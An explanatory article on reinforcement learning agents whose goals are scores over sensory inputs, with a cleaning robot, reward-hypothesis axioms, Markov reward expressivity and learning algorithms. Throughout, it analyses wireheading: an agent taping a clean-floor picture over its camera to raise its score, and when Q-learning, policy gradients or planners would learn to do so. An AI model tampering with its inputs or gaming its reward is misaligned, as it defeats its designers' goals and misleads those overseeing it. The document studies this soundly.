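# Reinforcement learning agents whose goals are defined over sensory inputs

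## The agent, its inputs and the function that scores them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Everything outside the agent is its environment. The agent acts on the environment and receives inputs from it, and a rule assigns a number to how well things are going. Learning shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that bring higher numbers.

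An agent has contact with its environment only through its inputs, such as a camera image or a temperature reading, so the simplest way to give it a goal is to score those inputs. A designer can send a reward, which is a number that arrives along with the other inputs, or write a utility function that computes a number from the inputs received so far. In both cases the goal concerns what reaches the agent, while the designer usually wants something in the environment itself, such as a clean floor. Inputs that score well usually mean the designer has got what they wanted. This fails when the inputs are a poor guide to the world, and most severely when the agent can raise its score by manipulating its inputs directly, which researchers call wireheading.

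### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns an input. Some authors call the input an "observation", "perception" or "percept", using "percept" mostly when it includes a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its inputs are a camera image, a microphone signal, other sensor readings and a reward. Rewards can be rare, as in chess, where the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

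In symbols, aₜ is the action at step t and xₜ is the input that follows it. The history after t steps is the whole record so far:

hₜ = a₁x₁a₂x₂ … aₜxₜ

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability μ(xₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ) of each possible input xₜ, given the history hₜ₋₁ and the latest action aₜ. Together, they determine the probability of every history. A history starts empty, and each step adds an action given by the policy and then an input drawn from the environment's probabilities.

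Let sₜ be the score at step t. The value of a policy is the total score it can expect:

V(π) = E[ s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + … + γᵐ⁻¹sₘ ]

E stands for the average over all histories, each weighted by its probability under π and μ. The horizon m is the number of steps that count, which Hutter calls the agent's lifetime. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later scores. At γ = 0.9, a point ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point now. At γ = 1 all steps count equally, and the horizon normally has to be finite because the sum may otherwise grow without limit. With γ below 1 and bounded scores, the total stays finite even if the agent runs forever. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

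An agent rarely has the true μ, so it has to plan with an estimate. AIXI, Hutter's incomputable ideal agent, uses an average over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

### A cleaning robot with a one-bit camera

For example, a cleaning robot might have only one input, a single bit from a camera. The camera reads 1 when the floor looks clean and 0 when it does not, and the robot's score is the number of 1s. At each step while the robot cleans, there is a 0.8 probability that the floor is clean and the camera reads 1. A floor left alone is clean with probability 0.1. The robot can also tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens. This takes one step, during which the camera reads 0, and the camera reads 1 at every step afterwards.

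Over ten steps without discounting, cleaning has a value of 10 × 0.8 = 8, while taping at the first step has a value of 0 + 9 × 1 = 9. The robot does best to tape immediately, because each step of cleaning before taping replaces a guaranteed reward of 1 with a 0.8 chance of that reward. But the floor is clean on about one step in ten under the taping policy and on eight in ten under the cleaning policy.

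Whether cleaning or taping scores higher depends on the horizon. Over m steps cleaning scores 0.8m and taping scores m − 1, so the two tie at five steps and taping leads over any longer run. A robot that plans only three or four steps ahead will clean the floor, because taping scores nothing on the first step and the remaining steps are too few to make up the difference. Discounting has a similar effect. If the robot runs forever with discount factor γ, cleaning is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and taping is worth γ/(1 − γ), so taping is ahead when γ exceeds 0.8.

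These sums assume that the robot's estimates are right. Taping is the optimal policy for the score the designer wrote down, not the result of a mistake about the world or a bug in the robot's planning.

### Partial observability

A state of the world is a full description of the environment at one moment, with everything in it that bears on what can happen next. An environment is partially observable when different states can produce the same input. The standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them under each action, the probabilities of each observation in each state, a reward function and a discount factor. Once the taping step is over, or if it never happens, the robot's world has four states:

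| State of the world | Camera reading, and score | Point for a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, bare lens | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, bare lens | 0 | 0 |
| Clean floor, taped lens | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, taped lens | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four states give a reading of 1. The score is wrong only in the bottom row, but the robot spends nine steps in ten there once the tape is on. The history contains more information than the current reading, since a record of the taping action shows that later 1s give no information about the floor. A plain count of 1s doesn't use that record.

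A designer who cares about the floor might prefer to give the robot the state and score that instead of the inputs. This is easy in a board game or a simulator, because the program that runs the game already stores the state. Outside a simulator, nobody has the state to give. The designer can add a second camera or a dirt sensor, but these only provide more input.

Another reason to define the score on inputs is that an agent can learn to predict them. Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, a set of slides on agents that maximise expected utility, observes that a prediction of the next input can be checked one step later, so the agent can learn from its errors. An estimate of what lies behind the inputs generally can't be checked this way, because the agent has no direct access to it. The robot can check at every step whether the camera read 1 as predicted, but not whether the floor under a taped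 lens is clean. If the score depends on inputs alone, the robot doesn't need that second estimate and can treat the environment as a black box that turns actions into inputs. Hay also points out that the interface fixes the format of the inputs, whereas what a designer cares about could be anything. This is a large part of why theories of general agents, which are meant for environments that nobody has described beforehand, tend to begin with scores on inputs.

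### Three forms of the score

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is part of the input. Each input splits into an observation and a reward, xₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), and the score is simply rₜ. The reward comes from a source outside the agent, perhaps a person with a button or the points counter of a video game, which can use facts missing from the agent's observations. For example, the robot's owner could look under the sofa before sending a 1. The owner also only needs to recognise a clean floor, not define one. But the reward follows the goal only as long as the process that produces it does. Hay writes that the environment needs a robust structure that ties the reward signal to what people care about, and that if this structure is imperfect, the agent will not in general achieve what they care about.

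A designer can also choose a function of the current input in advance, so that sₜ = u(xₜ). The cleaning robot works this way, with u(1) = 1 and u(0) = 0. With a better camera, u might be an image classifier that rates each picture for dirt. Nobody has to send rewards while the robot runs, but the designer must decide beforehand which inputs are good. Because u depends only on the current input, it gives a photograph of a clean floor the same score as a real clean floor if the two look alike to the camera, regardless of how the robot produced that input.

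The most general form is a function of the whole history, U(hₘ) = U(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ), which assigns one number to a complete run instead of summing over steps. It can depend on order, repetition and the agent's own actions. For example, it could count the 1s only in runs where the robot never issued the taping command. Papers differ on whether to include the actions. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) applies its utility function to the sequence of perceptions alone. For the robot, such a function would depend only on the bits. The taped run of ten steps reads 0 followed by nine 1s, and honest cleaning produces the same sequence about 2.7 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁹), so the function cannot penalise the taped run without also penalising those honest runs.

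A function of the current input can reproduce a reward by reading off the reward component, and a function of the history can reproduce either a reward or a function of the current input by adding up the scores step by step. Heinisch makes this point about rewards in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) and concludes that writing a utility function over histories is strictly harder than supplying rewards, because the designer has to have the whole function ready ahead of time, while a person who gives rewards can judge each case as it comes up.

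### Utility over states of the world

All of these functions take inputs as arguments, and some also take actions. A utility function over states of the world takes states instead. For the robot, it could count the steps on which the floor is clean. This would reverse the ranking of the two policies, because over ten steps cleaning has a utility of 8 and taping has a utility of 1.

Hay sets out what an agent needs in order to maximise such a function. The designer picks some variable in the world, which Hay calls the effect, and gives each of its possible values e a utility U(e). For an air conditioner the effect would be the temperature of the room over time, and in the most general case it would be the state of the universe for some number of years. The agent needs a way to predict its inputs, as before. It also needs a rule P(e | h) for inferring the effect from a complete history h. The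 expected utility of that history is then

Σₑ U(e) P(e | h)

With rewards the inference is trivial, because the rewards are already in the history.

Two of Hay's examples show how much that rule can matter. In the first, a thermostat loses points according to the squared difference between the room's temperature and the setting on the dial. If its thermometer is perfect, it makes no difference whether the designer scores the readings or the room. The second takes place in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent observes and controls only parts of the board, but its utility is the number of gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) on the entire board. Counting only the gliders in view would be a different goal, because the agent would then gain nothing from a glider that formed out of its sight.

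*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that classifies agents by what their utility functions apply to, notes that many toy agents have a one-to-one match between states and observations, so their utility functions can be described as applying to either. It adds that an agent that does not know it can fool its sensors will act the same whether its utility is over observations or over the environment. If the robot's model of its options does not include the tape, cleaning is the best policy under both utility functions. Months of clean floors would then be weak evidence about which one the robot is maximising.

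### From AIXI's rewards to utilities over histories

The literature on this question grew out of AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI receives an observation and a reward at each step and picks the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards over its lifetime. Hay's framework includes AIXI as the special case where the effect is the sequence of rewards. Hay argued that this was the wrong case to aim for, because people who build an agent do not measure their success by how much reward it receives. The slides and Hay's thesis of the same title both date from September 2005, although later papers cite a version from 2007.

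De Blanc replaced the reward with a utility function over infinite sequences of perceptions and kept the rest of the setting. He wanted to prove a theorem about unbounded utilities, and he called this choice of domain perhaps the most philosophically questionable of the paper's assumptions. He compared it to assuming that a person does not care about family and friends, only about his or her perception of them. The human counterpart of the tape would be a flawless film of happy relatives, which most people would presumably turn down. However, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* includes among its examples of observation-based agents humans who would enter an "experience machine", a device from a philosophical thought experiment that gives its users whatever experiences they like.

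In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected to rewards on safety grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning in the real world can define only agents that maximise expected reward, and that such agents will often work against people because human goals are different. Dewey proposed using observation-utility functions instead. These are functions over whole histories, meant to infer from the actions and inputs what has happened in the world, and the agent would learn which of them is the right one.

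In late 2012, Heinisch then made this change in AIXI's definition itself, replacing the sum of rewards with a utility for every possible future history. Heinisch compared AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which the agent tries to push as high as possible without being able to connect them to anything in the environment. A utility over histories was meant to supply that connection. Heinisch admitted that describing the patterns people value is the "really hard question", but still called the approach strictly safer than rewards. A commenter replied that a machine with only sensory data still needs a way to tell real utility from apparent utility.

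A follow-up post that December, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, developed the same objection. A utility function defined over the history still depends only on what the agent can see. Because the history includes actions, the designer can penalise those that look like tampering, but the agent will exploit any gap in the list of penalties. The post proposed applying the utility function to the program that generates the world, together with the agent's actions. For the cleaning robot, that program would include the floor, so the robot would gain nothing from the tape, and the post claimed that no danger of wireheading remains. But the utility function must now be able to find the floor, and determine whether it is clean, inside any program that could have produced the robot's string of bits. The post did not describe how to do this.

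## What a score over inputs can and cannot express

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If this is right, a designer can express any goal as a reward, and using the more general functions of the history only adds work. The hypothesis concerns only what rewards can describe, and is separate from the later claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

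The reward hypothesis as worded is too vague to prove or refute, because it doesn't define a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave each phrase a precise meaning and worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They read "received" in two ways. The agent might compute the reward from its own observations, or a designer with different observations might send it. Their main theorem covers both cases, with the designer's observations replacing the agent's in the second.

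### From preferences to utilities

Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories. Environments and agents can behave randomly, so the preferences also have to cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms for preferences of this kind:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. A tie is allowed, but having no view is not.
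- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin flip between A and C is at least as good as the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function U assigns each history a number such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected U.

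The proof shows how to find the utilities. Suppose the cleaning robot's best history has ten 1s and a utility of 1, and its worst has no 1s and a utility of 0. To find the utility of a history with six 1s, the designer compares it with a gamble that yields the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees a p at which the designer is indifferent, and that p is the utility. Only the zero point and unit are arbitrary.

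A utility over histories can be written as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let the reward for each step be the change in utility that the step causes, U(history with the new step) − U(history before it). These changes add up to the utility of the whole run, minus the constant utility of the empty history. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward instead, which depends only on the latest step.

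### The extra axiom for a Markov reward

Let z stand for one step, an action together with its input, and let z·h be the history that starts with z and continues with h. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about what happens to a preference when the same step z comes before both options. In terms of utilities, each step z must have a number γ(z) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B,

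U(z·A) − U(z·B) = γ(z) × [U(A) − U(B)]

A first step z can shrink the gap in value between two continuations, A and B, by a factor γ(z) that depends only on z, but it can't widen or reverse the gap. The Temporal γ-Indifference axiom expresses this as indifference between two lotteries. One gives z·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(z)) and B otherwise, and the other gives z·B with the same probability and A otherwise. When γ(z) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin flips, and the axiom means that it doesn't matter whether z delays A or B.

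The reward follows quickly from the equation. Let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then

U(z·A) = U(z) + γ(z) × U(A)

and U(z) is the reward for step z. Applying the rule again to each later step gives the total r(z₁) + γ(z₁)r(z₂) + γ(z₁)γ(z₂)r(z₃) and so on. A constant γ below 1 produces the usual discounted sum, γ = 1 produces a plain total, and a factor of 0 ends an episode because nothing after it counts. The theorem also runs the other way, since any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms.

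Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar result for agents that observe the full state of the world. Under their axiom, memorylessness, the path to a state never changes which future from that state is better. The axiom yields a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on all later rewards. The multiplier can exceed 1, so a step can make later rewards count for more. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ is allowed to exceed 1.

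Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a sum with no multipliers. Additivity lets an agent optimise one part of a trajectory while ignoring the parts that are already fixed. If only the start and end states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics, the utility is a number for the final state minus a number for the first.

Utility functions over histories can express every goal that a sum of rewards can, and some that a sum of Markov rewards, which depend only on the current input, cannot. Suppose someone wants a warning light to blink. At each step, an agent switches the light on or off and receives 1 for on or 0 for off as input. Over two steps, the person prefers 01 and 10 to 00 and 11. A utility function over histories can assign 1 to the first pair and 0 to the second. With a Markov reward, preferring 01 to 00 requires a higher reward for 1 than for 0,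 because the first steps are identical, and preferring 10 to 11 requires the opposite. Including the previous input in the current one solves this problem by letting the reward depend on both. This works when the goal needs only a little memory, but some goals depend on the whole history.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the same limit in terms of behaviour in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A designer writes a reward to convey a task to an agent in a small environment with a known set of states. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories of fixed length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments, even though the reward can depend on the true state.

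One of their examples has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are therefore 12 (action 1 on the left, action 2 on the right) and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22. To keep the arithmetic simple, let either action move Bob to the other state. The value of a policy is then the sum of what it earns on the left and what it earns on the right. Write L₁ and L₂ for the total discounted reward from using action 1 or 2 on the left, and R₁ and R₂ for the same on the right:

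V(12) = L₁ + R₂ and V(21) = L₂ + R₁

V(11) = L₁ + R₁ and V(22) = L₂ + R₂

The values of the two acceptable policies, 12 and 21, add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones, 11 and 22. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. If Alice makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever of the four it is.

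In Abel and colleagues' second type of counterexample, Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce the same histories, so a goal about what happens can't rank one above the other. The reply is fair, but a designer might still care how the agent would act if it reached that state by accident.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly using environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and this happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time.

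These results matter less to a designer who would be happy with a single good policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the agent observes the state, any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal under a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Alice could therefore settle for 12. However, she would already have to know which policy she wants, and people usually use reinforcement learning because they don't know this.

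### Constraints, risk and target distributions

Some goals violate the original four axioms, so even a utility function over whole histories can't express them. For example, a taxi company might want to maximise fares while keeping the expected number of near misses per day at 1 or below. Plan A earns 6 with 1 near miss, and plan B earns 10 with 2. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the company flips a coin each morning and leaves the taxi in the garage on heads. Plan A then earns 3 on average with 0.5 near misses, and plan B earns 5 with 1. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained goals in general, and show that they can also violate continuity.

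A designer can use several rewards at once instead of combining everything into one number. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies, including the pair 12 and 21, has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressive power always comes from giving up at least one of the axioms. Whether that is a drawback depends on how seriously one takes the axioms. The taxi company's rule seems reasonable to want, even though it violates independence.

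Aversion to risk can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it got first, so that the total is always 1. A policy that doesn't depend on the first reward can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first reward to the state.

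Active inference, a theory of behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, describes goals in another way. The agent has a target distribution, P\*, which gives high probability to the inputs it prefers, and it acts to bring the actual distribution close to the target. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P_π is the distribution of histories under policy π, the divergence of P_π from P\* is

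Σₕ P_π(h) log P_π(h) − Σₕ P_π(h) log P\*(h)

The first sum is the negative of the entropy of P_π, where entropy measures how spread out the histories are. The second sum is the expected value of log P\*(h), so the agent in effect has a utility function U(h) = log P\*(h). An agent that minimises the whole expression therefore maximises the expected value of an ordinary utility function over histories, plus a bonus for producing more varied histories.

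No utility function can reproduce that bonus. Suppose the only input is a single bit, and the target is an even chance of 0 and 1. The agent should strictly prefer a coin flip to a certain 0 or a certain 1. But the expected utility of a coin flip is the average of the two utilities, and an average can't be higher than both. The difference is smaller over a long run, because a function of the history can reward runs in which about half of the bits are 1s.

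Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, apply a related approach to animal and human learning. They adopt Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a preference over distributions of experience. They group distributions that are equally good and measure how far a policy is from a group, taking the divergence in the other direction. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two levers and aims for a fixed number of wins. Under their method, the agent chooses the levers in proportions that match the target distribution, which resembles the "probability matching" that experimenters have observed in people.

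### Any agent can be written as a maximiser

A utility function over histories can fit choices that appear to violate transitivity. Suppose a machine takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. No utilities for A, B and C fit these choices, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. But the history also records which offer the machine received, so the choices fit a function that assigns 1 to "offered C or A, took C" and to the machine's other two choices, and 0 to everything else.

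An early draft of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* extends this to every agent. For any rule that gives an action after each history, we can define U as 1 for histories in which every action agrees with the rule and 0 for all others. An agent that maximises U will follow the rule exactly, whether the rule is to clean floors, tape over cameras or spin in circles. Dewey concluded that such maximisers share no characteristic behaviour, because they include all agents.

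Critics of the construction object that its utility function U doesn't help find the best action, because one must first run the original agent to see what it does and then label that action with a 1. Defenders answer that the result is still a utility maximiser, which is all the theorem requires. Both points are correct. The construction proves that the form is universal, so knowing only that an agent maximises some function of its history gives no way to predict what it will do. Prediction requires knowing something more about the function, for example that it is simple or that it ignores the agent's actions.

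The construction works only if the history includes actions. If a utility function takes only inputs, two policies that always produce the same inputs must get the same value, so the function can't make only one of them optimal. Giving every history the same utility, for example, makes both optimal, but it also makes every other policy optimal.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Including actions doesn't remove the most basic limit on input-based goals. Suppose two worlds differ in ways that matter to the designer, but under every policy they give the agent the same probabilities of inputs. Then every input-based utility function ranks all policies in the same order in both worlds. The proof uses the notation of the interaction loop, with a finite run of m steps:

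1. The probability of a history a₁x₁…aₘxₘ is the product of two parts. The policy's part multiplies the probabilities of the actions, π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁x₁) and so on. The world's part multiplies the probabilities of the inputs, μ(x₁ | a₁) × μ(x₂ | a₁x₁a₂) and so on.
2. Consider a policy that performs a₁, …, aₘ in order whatever happens. Its own part equals 1, so the probability of receiving x₁, …, xₘ is just the world's part. By assumption, this probability is the same in both worlds. Any sequence of actions has a policy like this, so the world's part is the same for every history.
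3. For any other policy, the policy's part depends only on the history, not on which world the agent is in. Every history therefore has the same probability in both worlds.
4. The value of a policy is the sum of U(h) × P(h) over all histories. Neither factor differs between the worlds, so each policy has the same value in both.

The order of the policies and the set of optimal policies are therefore also the same. A target distribution or a constraint on expected rewards has the same limitation, because it also depends only on the probabilities of histories.

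Suppose the cleaning robot has a command that does different things in two houses. In House A, it tapes the picture of a clean floor over the lens. In House B, it starts a machine that washes and seals the floor, which then stays clean. In both houses the camera reads 0 while the command runs and 1 at every step afterwards. Cleaning works as before. The table gives the expected scores over ten steps and the expected number of steps on which the floor is actually clean.

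| Policy | Count of 1s | Count of 1s, but 0 for any run with the command | Clean steps in House A | Clean steps in House B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at every step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Issue the command first | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

If the function can depend on actions, the designer can choose between the two middle columns. The plain count of 1s is right for House B, and the count with the penalty is right for House A. But either function gives the same ranking in both houses, so it is wrong in one of them. The designer has to know which house the robot is in, and the robot can never learn this from its inputs. If the robot could peel off the tape, the inputs would differ between the houses and the theorem would no longer apply.

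Rewards from an owner who looks at the floor can avoid the limit, because they are part of the robot's input and would differ between the two houses. This only helps if the owner can see more than the robot. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving the feedback see only part of what happens. A correct model of what those people believe sometimes removes all ambiguity about what they want. In other cases, many goals still fit the same feedback, and the best policy for one of them can be arbitrarily bad for the people's actual goal.

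Under the theorem, an agent can also care about things it never perceives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity and may never see the person in Africa whose life she saves. The post scores an unseen reward as Hay scores an effect, by its expected value given what the agent has perceived. For the robot, if p is the probability of being in House B, the command is worth 1 + 8p clean steps and cleaning is worth 8, so the command is better when p is above 7/8. The expected value is again a function of the history, but p now comes from the agent's prior beliefs, and experience will never correct it.

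### Rewards that grade one image at a time

In the 2019 post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for a stronger conclusion about narrower classes of function. Turner imagines a reward that scores each camera image as a wise and moral person would after long thought. Even such a person wouldn't have enough information, because many states of the world can produce the same image. A black image might mean that the lights are off or that something terrible has happened, and an image of people dying might be real or edited.

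In another of Turner's examples, the reward rises with the number of blue pixels. A designer might hope that the agent will look at blue objects, but a capable agent could get more reward by showing itself solid blue images forever. Whether it can do so depends on the environment. One commenter describes an agent that should gather blue blocks together and is rewarded for seeing blue. The reward works well if the agent can only move blocks, but badly if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that a reward function can be judged only together with the environment it will operate in. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that, for Markov rewards on states, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

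In the comments, Turner makes a sharper claim about rewards that are linear in the camera's colour values. Such a reward multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by fixed weights and adds up the results. The highest score comes from an image in which every value with a positive weight is at its maximum and every value with a negative weight is at its minimum. A real scene is unlikely to look like this, but a screen in front of the lens could display it. Turner claims that it would be disastrous for AIXI to maximise any such reward, unless all the weights are zero and every policy scores the same. If that is right, choosing different weights would not solve the problem.

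This last step is an argument, not a theorem. It assumes that the agent can put such an image in front of the camera, and that an agent determined to keep it there would do great harm. Turner also lists exceptions. The problem is probably less severe when the inputs are rich, and it doesn't affect methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations. It also disappears in a finite, deterministic, fully observable environment, where some Markov reward makes a desirable policy the only optimal one.

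Turner later added a "No longer endorsed" notice to the copy of the post on Turner's own site, *against rewards over observations*. In it, Turner explains that reward doesn't specify a goal for a trained system, and in many cases acts more like a learning rate that varies across the training data. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* likewise argues that utility functions rank outcomes, whereas rewards change how a trained agent thinks. This objection applies to trained agents, but AIXI by definition chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so the argument about linear rewards still applies to it.

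## How learning algorithms turn the score into behaviour

AIXI calculates the expected score of every possible plan and picks the best one. No practical system can do this, so a learning algorithm instead uses past scores to adjust numbers inside the agent that determine what it does next. Temporal-difference learning stores estimates of future score, policy gradient methods store a tendency to take each action, and model-based planning stores a model of the environment and a predictor of the score. These methods differ in whether the agent still computes anything about the score after training.

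### Temporal-difference learning

The standard example is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted score that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The state here is whatever summary of the history the agent uses. After each step the agent has a reward r and a new state s′, and it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

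The expression r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is a new estimate of the same quantity, based on the reward just received and the best action b in the new state. The bracket is the gap between the new and old estimates. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the update closes. Over many updates, a late reward raises the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

The score affects the agent only through the reward r during training. After training, the agent has a table of Q values, or a neural network that approximates one, and takes the action with the highest value. If someone then disconnected the source of rewards and left the other inputs alone, the agent would act exactly as before.

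Suppose the cleaning robot learns this way with γ = 0.9. The camera can't show whether the lens is taped, so the robot records whether it has issued the taping command and has two states, bare lens and covered lens. Training runs in episodes, and the designer removes the tape before each one. The robot treats the end of an episode as an interruption, so its estimates still include the scores that would have followed.

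If the robot always cleans, its estimate for cleaning settles around 8, because 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8. The covered state has a value of 10, since it gives a reward of 1 at every step and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Taping gives no reward at first and then leads to the covered state, so its true value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. But a robot that never tapes updates only its estimate for cleaning. Its estimate for taping stays at the starting value of 0, and the robot keeps cleaning however long training lasts.

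Designers usually make a learner explore by having it take a random action now and then, so the robot will sometimes tape the lens and spend the rest of the episode collecting 1s. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, its estimate for the covered state after n covered steps is 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). The estimate for taping moves towards 0.9 times the covered state's estimate, so it can overtake cleaning only after the covered state's estimate passes 8/0.9, or about 8.89, which takes 219 covered steps. The switch also needs at least 21 tapings, because the estimate for taping changes only when the robot tapes the lens. After the switch, the robot tapes the lens at the start of nearly every episode.

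With a discount factor below 0.8, exploration doesn't cause this switch. At γ = 0.7, for example, cleaning is worth 2.67 and taping 2.33, so trying the tape only confirms that cleaning is better. The restarts also matter, because if nobody removed the tape, the robot could tape only once and could never compare the two actions again.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy π_θ is usually a neural network with weights θ, which takes in a history and gives a probability for each action. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent finishes an episode and then makes an update for every action it took:

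θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π_θ(a | h)

G is the discounted total score that followed action a, and ∇ log π_θ(a | h) is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely after history h. Designers usually subtract a baseline from G, such as the average total from similar situations, so that an action becomes more likely if G was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

The score sets the size and direction of each change to the weights, which is why Turner compared it to a learning rate. After training, only the weights remain. They determine the probability of each action and need not contain any estimate of the score.

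For the robot, let p be the probability that it tapes when the lens is bare. Each time it faces that choice, the average push on the log-odds of taping is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (value of taping − value of cleaning)

When p, the robot's probability of taping, is small, taping scores 9 and cleaning scores about 8, so the push towards taping is about equal to p. At p = 0.000001, the push is about a millionth. Taping scores higher whatever p is, but training raises p only in proportion to how often the robot already tapes, so a robot that starts with p = 0 never learns to tape.

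### Planning with a learned model

A model-based agent learns the probability of each next input given the history and the action. It also learns a predictor, r̂, that estimates the score of a predicted situation. Training adjusts r̂ to reduce its error, for example the squared difference (r̂ − r)², where r is the actual score. To act, the agent runs many candidate plans through the model, adds up each plan's predicted scores, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.

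The predictor learns from the real score, and the agent uses the predicted score in every decision. After training, the agent still has the model and the predictor, so it continues to compare plans by predicted score even if no more rewards arrive.

Planning with a learned model makes exploration less important. Suppose the robot has never taped its lens, but a leaflet once blew over the camera, and its model learned that a picture in front of the lens holds the reading constant. If the predictor gives a score of 1 whenever the camera reads 1, the planner calculates a total of 9 for taping and 8 for cleaning, so it tapes the lens at the first opportunity. The Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner would first have needed to tape the lens and receive the reward.

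The planner's behaviour also depends on what the predictor has learned. In episodes without tape, a camera reading of 1 and a clean floor occur together, so a predictor with access to richer inputs might have learned to respond to either one. The predictor may also overrate some unusual image, in which case plans that lead to that image will score highest and the search will select them.

### Being trained by a score and aiming at it

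Two robots that both clean throughout training and get the same scores can behave differently afterwards. One might be a policy-gradient learner that has never used the tape, and the other a planner whose model doesn't yet include the tape. If the owner leaves a roll of tape and a picture in the room and both robots learn what the tape does, the planner will cover its lens, because it chooses actions for the sake of the score. The policy-gradient learner has no reason to, because the score shaped it only by making cleaning more likely.

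*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will usually resemble the first robot. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without containing any explicit representation of reward.

Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When a person eats a pizza, the taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain might strengthen thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would grow stronger too, and Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading. But reward doesn't create thoughts about reward where there were none.

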